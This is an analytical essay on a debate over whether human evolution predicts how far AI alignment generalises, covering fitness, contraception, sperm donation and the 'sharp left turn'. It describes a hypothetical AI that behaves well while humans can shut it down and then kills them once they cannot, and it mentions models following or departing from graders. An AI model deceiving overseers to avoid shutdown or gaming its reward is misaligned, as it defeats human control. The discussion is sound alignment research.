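If fitness is only a measure, we learn little from people's failure to pursue it. We should ask instead whether they have lost the particular desires that selection favoured, and Sotala thought they mostly have not. Selection favoured caring about one's offspring, and most parents work hard to keep their children alive. It also favoured sexual jealousy in some circumstances, and people still feel it.

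He also objected to the idea that ancestral humans had children only because they wanted sex. Human infants need years of care to survive, so a desire for sex could never have been enough. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, he lists two other desires: to have children, and to protect and care for children, including other people's. People want each of these for its own sake.

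On this view, people had always limited how many children they raised, and contraception gave them a new way to do it. Sotala's evidence comes from *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which describes infanticide in several South American foraging societies. The Aché of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, because parents who were always on the move could not carry and feed more than a few. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family. During one period of fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide, often because the mother was not yet in a stable relationship.

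The book also links family size to how much support children need and how much work they do. Foragers, whose children depend on them well into their teens, prefer small families, while farmers, whose children start work early, have more children. Sotala inferred that selection had given humans many desires and a complicated way of weighing them against one another, which leads to small or large families depending on conditions. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that growing wealth is returning modern people to forager-like habits. If so, the evolved weighing should produce small families today. Sotala also cited a 2022 survey in which 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any, which he took to mean that the other 78% had or wanted them.

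He then drew the opposite lesson for AI from that of Yudkowsky and Soares. Humans have become far more capable and still care about their children. When people put something else first, they are acting on another desire that selection also favoured. An AI trained to care about human values and nothing else would have no such competing desires, so its alignment might generalise even better than that of humans. He called this weak evidence and said there were more direct arguments about AI, some of them worrying.

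### Infanticide and contraception

The pseudonymous writer gwern objected that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception. A woman who kills a newborn has already gone through the dangers and heavy physical demands of pregnancy. Introducing contraception therefore has large effects wherever it happens. Sotala replied that he had not meant that the two were equivalent or that infanticide had no serious drawbacks.

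Another commenter thought gwern had overstated the danger and cited a German midwife who recorded one maternal death in 350 births. At that rate, a woman who gave birth six times would have about a 1.7% risk of dying in childbirth. That is still a high risk for a way of limiting family size, and each birth also requires months of pregnancy and extra food.

Infanticide among foragers also differs from modern contraception in its effect on fitness. Suppose 30% of children survive when a forager tries to raise six, and 70% survive when a forager raises three. The smaller family has 2.1 survivors on average and the larger one has 1.8, so limiting family size leaves more surviving offspring. Now suppose that medicine and plentiful food raise survival to 99% for families of either size. The smaller family then has about 3 survivors and the larger one about 6, so the same restraint halves the number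 of surviving offspring. One commenter noted that birds of prey let some chicks starve when food is scarce, and nobody would call them misaligned with evolution for it.

The anthropological evidence therefore supports Sotala's claim that people have always limited their families. It can't show that nothing has changed, because limiting births may once have increased the number of surviving children, whereas now it reduces that number. Another commenter pointed out that many industrial societies now have birth rates too low to replace the population, which forager societies did not. This also counts against the suggestion that wealth is simply returning people to the family sizes of foragers.

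Sotala acknowledged falling birth rates. He gave them less weight than the fact that most people still want children, partly because the fall is recent and may not last.

### Sperm donors

gwern's other objection was about sperm banks. A man who wanted to spread his genes could donate sperm and have dozens or hundreds of children at little cost, yet almost no men try. gwern's *Ethical sperm donation* collects figures from news reports. One donor learned that he had 70 children and apparently had more than 200 by 2013. At Cryos, a large Danish sperm bank, the average donor could assume that he had fathered 25.

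A man who has 200 children through sperm donation has a hundred times as many as a man with two. gwern argued that readers of Sotala's post knew about this option, could predict its effect on their genes and still spent their time on something else. If present conditions lasted for thousands of years, selection would produce men with a strong urge to donate, but men today can foresee this without feeling the urge. gwern thought it would bode badly for humanity if an AI were only as well aligned with human values as these men are with fitness.

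Sperm donation offers most men less opportunity to have children than the record holders' cases suggest. Sperm banks turn most applicants away, and many countries limit how often a donor can be used. BioEdge (2025) reports a cap of 15 children per clinic donor in Germany and of 10 families in the United Kingdom, while the United States has guidelines but no legal limit. Men can also donate privately. A commenter under Sotala's post estimated that shipping one donation costs about $125 and leads to a pregnancy one time in ten, or roughly $1,250 per pregnancy, often paid by the recipient. The caps don't remove the objection, because even 15 children would be several times the usual number.

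The number of children a man can gain by donating also depends on how many other men donate. Suppose women want 100,000 donor-conceived children. If 1,000 men supply the sperm, they average 100 children each, but if 10 million men do, they average one child per hundred men. So gwern's figures are a fair estimate of what one more donor could gain while donors are rare, but not of how many children men as a group are forgoing.

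Sotala answered that human ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured donating to them, and that this is enough to explain why men don't. It does explain the behaviour, but gwern could accept the explanation and keep the warning, because an AI will also meet some opportunities that its training lacked. The reply does rule out the idea that men once wanted to maximise their descendants and then lost the desire.

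### Different ways to measure the divergence

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell measures evolution's success by the number of copies of human genes, and by that measure humans have done enormously well. The dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* discusses his argument.

A commenter on Sotala's post added that if intelligence tended to break a species' alignment with evolution, we should see species that became intelligent and then died out as their numbers fell, but we don't. An opponent replied that humans may not have had enough new options yet. For example, if people could copy their minds into computers, many might stop passing on genes altogether. The first commenter called this speculation about the future, which can't support an argument from history. That is a fair answer to the claim that history already shows a catastrophe, but it doesn't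 show that humans would stay aligned with evolution in conditions they haven't yet met.

Another critic raised a further problem with Cannell's measure. Selection increases a gene's share of the population, whether the population grows or shrinks. The trees in the textbook example replaced the bushes even though the average harvest fell. So neither a large human population nor a shrinking one shows whether people do what selection favours.

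tailcalled's 2024 post shows how much such verdicts depend on what one counts. By number of individuals, the most successful species is apparently *Pelagibacter communis*, a tiny ocean bacterium with about 10²⁸ members. By weight, most life is plants, especially trees, and by energy flow, algae and grasses lead. tailcalled knew of no measure on which humans came first, though a commenter proposed the energy that a species controls, which would include power stations and engines. Sotala replied that asking about the inclusive fitness of a whole species is something of a category mistake, because biologists usually assign fitness to types within a species.

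The dispute over humans involves at least four measures:

| What one measures | Result for humans today | Who relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Total copies of human genes | A great success | Cannell |
| Children per man, compared with what a donor could have | A very large shortfall | gwern |
| Birth rates, compared with those of foragers | Lower, and too low to replace the population in many countries | Several of Sotala's critics |
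| Desires that selection favoured in human ancestors | Mostly still present | Sotala |

All four results can be true together, but they differ on whether humans diverged from anything and, if so, by how much. This makes it hard to use the human case to estimate how far an AI will diverge.

### The weak and strong versions

The commenter who compared evolution to AlphaGo accepted that humans still have the drives that selection favoured. The commenter's argument doesn't require any drive to appear or disappear, because an old drive can have new consequences. Suppose an AI's underlying drive is to make tiny metal squiggles. While people can switch it off, it makes them happy so that they leave it running. Once they can no longer do so, the same drive leads it to kill them and make squiggles.

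In reply, Sotala separated two claims that he thought people often conflated. The weak claim, to which he did not object, is that a behaviour or goal will persist even when conditions change and it no longer serves its original purpose. An AI trained to do X in one setting may therefore depart from X in another, to an unknown extent. The strong claim, which his post argued against, is that humans now do things completely divorced from what evolution optimised them for, so we have strong reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart from its training goal beyond recognition.

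He allowed that some authors might not have intended it. But Soares had written that alignment would "predictably fail to generalize", which is a much stronger claim than that there would be an unknown amount of change.

The weak claim doesn't depend on fitness being a target. A dark-winged moth on pale bark is exposed to birds whether selection was for dark colour, camouflage or fitness. The claim would also hold if conditions changed gradually, as the bark of English trees did.

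The strong claim does depend on fitness having been the target, because behaviour can be completely divorced from an objective only if there was one. Without that premise, human drives can still be judged by an effect they used to have, such as the number of surviving children they produced. That number has fallen, but by much less than the strong claim needs. gwern's comparison gives a larger gap by measuring people against the best they could do, but ancestral humans did not maximise their descendants either, so part of the gap comes from new opportunities to have more. Even a complete break in one species could not show that such breaks are the default. The strong claim may still be true of AI, but it needs support from outside human history.

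Soares also uses the comparison to predict how fast AI abilities will grow. Evolution built human brains, which then gained abilities far faster than evolution could add them, and he predicts the same pattern for AI training. Quintin Pope argued in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that this happened to humans for reasons specific to evolution. If Pope is right, there is one less reason to expect a sudden change of conditions, but a slower change could still give old drives new consequences.

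### How far behaviour can change when drives do not

Sotala's critic replied that the weak claim was the whole argument and was enough to produce a sharp left turn. Some human drives, such as those behind breathing and blinking, almost fix behaviour. Others, such as the desire for knowledge, the fear of death and altruism, leave people to work out what to do. For most of history these abstract drives had no visible effect on smallpox, because nobody understood the disease. Then, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, people learned to make vaccines, set up international bodies and wiped it out. An observer might have thought that a new drive had appeared.

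Sotala agreed that behaviour can change this much but doubted that such changes amount to a sharp left turn. People from the distant past wouldn't follow the technical details, but they would understand why anyone wanted to end disease, because they had lost relatives to it. Modern readers can likewise understand Homer's heroes. A warrior from an ancient tribe might despise office work, but he might change his mind if he saw that modern life also offered love, respect and power. Sotala thought people would generally be happy with an AI whose drives carried over to new situations in this way.

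This argument works for the smallpox example because people already shared and approved of the drives behind it. The squiggle-making AI also carries its original drive into a new situation, and its behaviour there is just as easy to understand. Continuity is reassuring only if the original drive was good, and the AI's conduct in training would not have shown that it wasn't. Sotala's reply therefore weakens the claim that a change of conditions is dangerous in itself, but leaves open whether training instils the right drives.

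### What Sotala's description predicts

Another commenter couldn't see how Sotala's way of describing evolution could make a false prediction. The fact that people have two eyes, for example, doesn't test the claim that evolution selected them to have two eyes. The commenter then wondered whether the point was that modern humans still value many of the things their ancestors valued, despite a very different environment.

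That would be a testable prediction, because it would have been wrong if most people had stopped wanting children once contraception separated sex from parenthood. The survey figures suggest that they haven't, although survey answers are weaker evidence than births.

The rest of the description is harder to test. Sotala said that a very complicated function weighs people's desires according to culture and circumstances, and that it operates as it always has. Unless we know the function, this claim is compatible with almost any birth rate. His account of which desires selection favoured is also partly a list of the desires people have now, so it's no surprise that the two match. To avoid this circularity, we would have to infer the favoured desires from evidence about ancestral conditions before looking at modern people. A desire to care for children passes that test easily, since infants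 have always died without care, but a desire to make art is a much less obvious candidate.

### Whether alignment should generalise well

The circularity matters for AI because developers have to name the goal before training. The commenter who called reward a measure of update strength illustrated this with the maze agent that kept going to the top right corner after Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese. The commenter considered this highly consistent with the agent's behaviour throughout training. Anyone who described that training as "selection for going to the corner" would say that the agent generalised perfectly, even though the developers had wanted it to find cheese.

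A commenter described the same problem by noting that one can say evolution optimises for fitness or for nearly random traits, and that developers optimise for aligned models or for models that score well on the training data. Sotala's optimism comes from pairing the detailed description of evolution (nearly random traits) with the idealised description of AI training (aligned models). Described in detail, evolution favoured whatever helped in the conditions of the time, and training favoured whatever scored well in the training environments. "Caring about human values" may describe neither what the graders measured nor what the model learned.

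The most direct challenge to his optimism came from a commenter who returned to the example of fur. In both cold and warm climates, selection has favoured the rule "if it is cold, grow long fur; otherwise grow short fur", and some animals change their coats. In principle, one could expand fitness into a huge collection of such rules, which selection would favour everywhere.

The commenter thought the full collection would be too complex for any animal to contain. Unused adaptations tend to decay, and a dragonfly would lose far more than it gained from a brain large enough to reason about fitness. For most of human evolution, people who tried to calculate fitness would probably have made too many mistakes, so simpler drives worked better. The gap between fitness and human goals would then come from the drawbacks of complexity, even if the criterion had stayed the same. The commenter expected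 reinforcement learning for human values to produce the simplest way to match those values on the training data.

Together with the CoinRun result, this undermines Sotala's argument that a constant criterion makes AI safer than evolution was.

One comment about evolution's limits gives more support to Sotala's side. A mutation that made people care directly about their genetic fitness without harming their other abilities would have spread quickly, but ordinary mutation has almost no chance of producing such a mutation. Developers don't face that obstacle with a language model, because it has learned about human values from text before anyone rewards it, so they can try to attach its behaviour to a concept it already has. Whether they succeed depends on the training, and we can't learn much about that from the evolution of moths or humans.

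### Understanding a goal without wanting it

A participant in the discussion of tailcalled's post proposed a narrower use of the human example. The first claim is that a learning process that rewards X will not necessarily produce models that want X. Most animals are trivial examples, since they have no idea what genetic fitness is. The second, stronger claim is that a model may not want X even if it fully understands X and knows that a process rewarding X created it. The participant thought humans were the only example of this.

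Neither step requires humans to be evolution's most successful organisms, so tailcalled's examples of bacteria and trees don't count against either step. The steps also don't require evolution to have had a single target. A biologist can understand inclusive fitness, know that natural selection shaped the human brain, and still choose to have no children. This refutes the claim that a sufficiently intelligent learner must adopt as its goal the measure that shaped it.

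The example is limited because fitness is not a signal that a person's brain learns from. A closer parallel would be a model that knows what its grader rewards and still does something else. The o3 checkpoints show that a model with that knowledge may or may not follow the grader, since the late checkpoint usually did and the early one did much less often.

Another difference is that human desires were in place long before anyone understood natural selection, whereas a language model knows about graders before reinforcement learning starts. The human case shows that a learner can understand a criterion without wanting to satisfy it. But it can't tell us how often that will happen with models, because people acquired their understanding under such different conditions.
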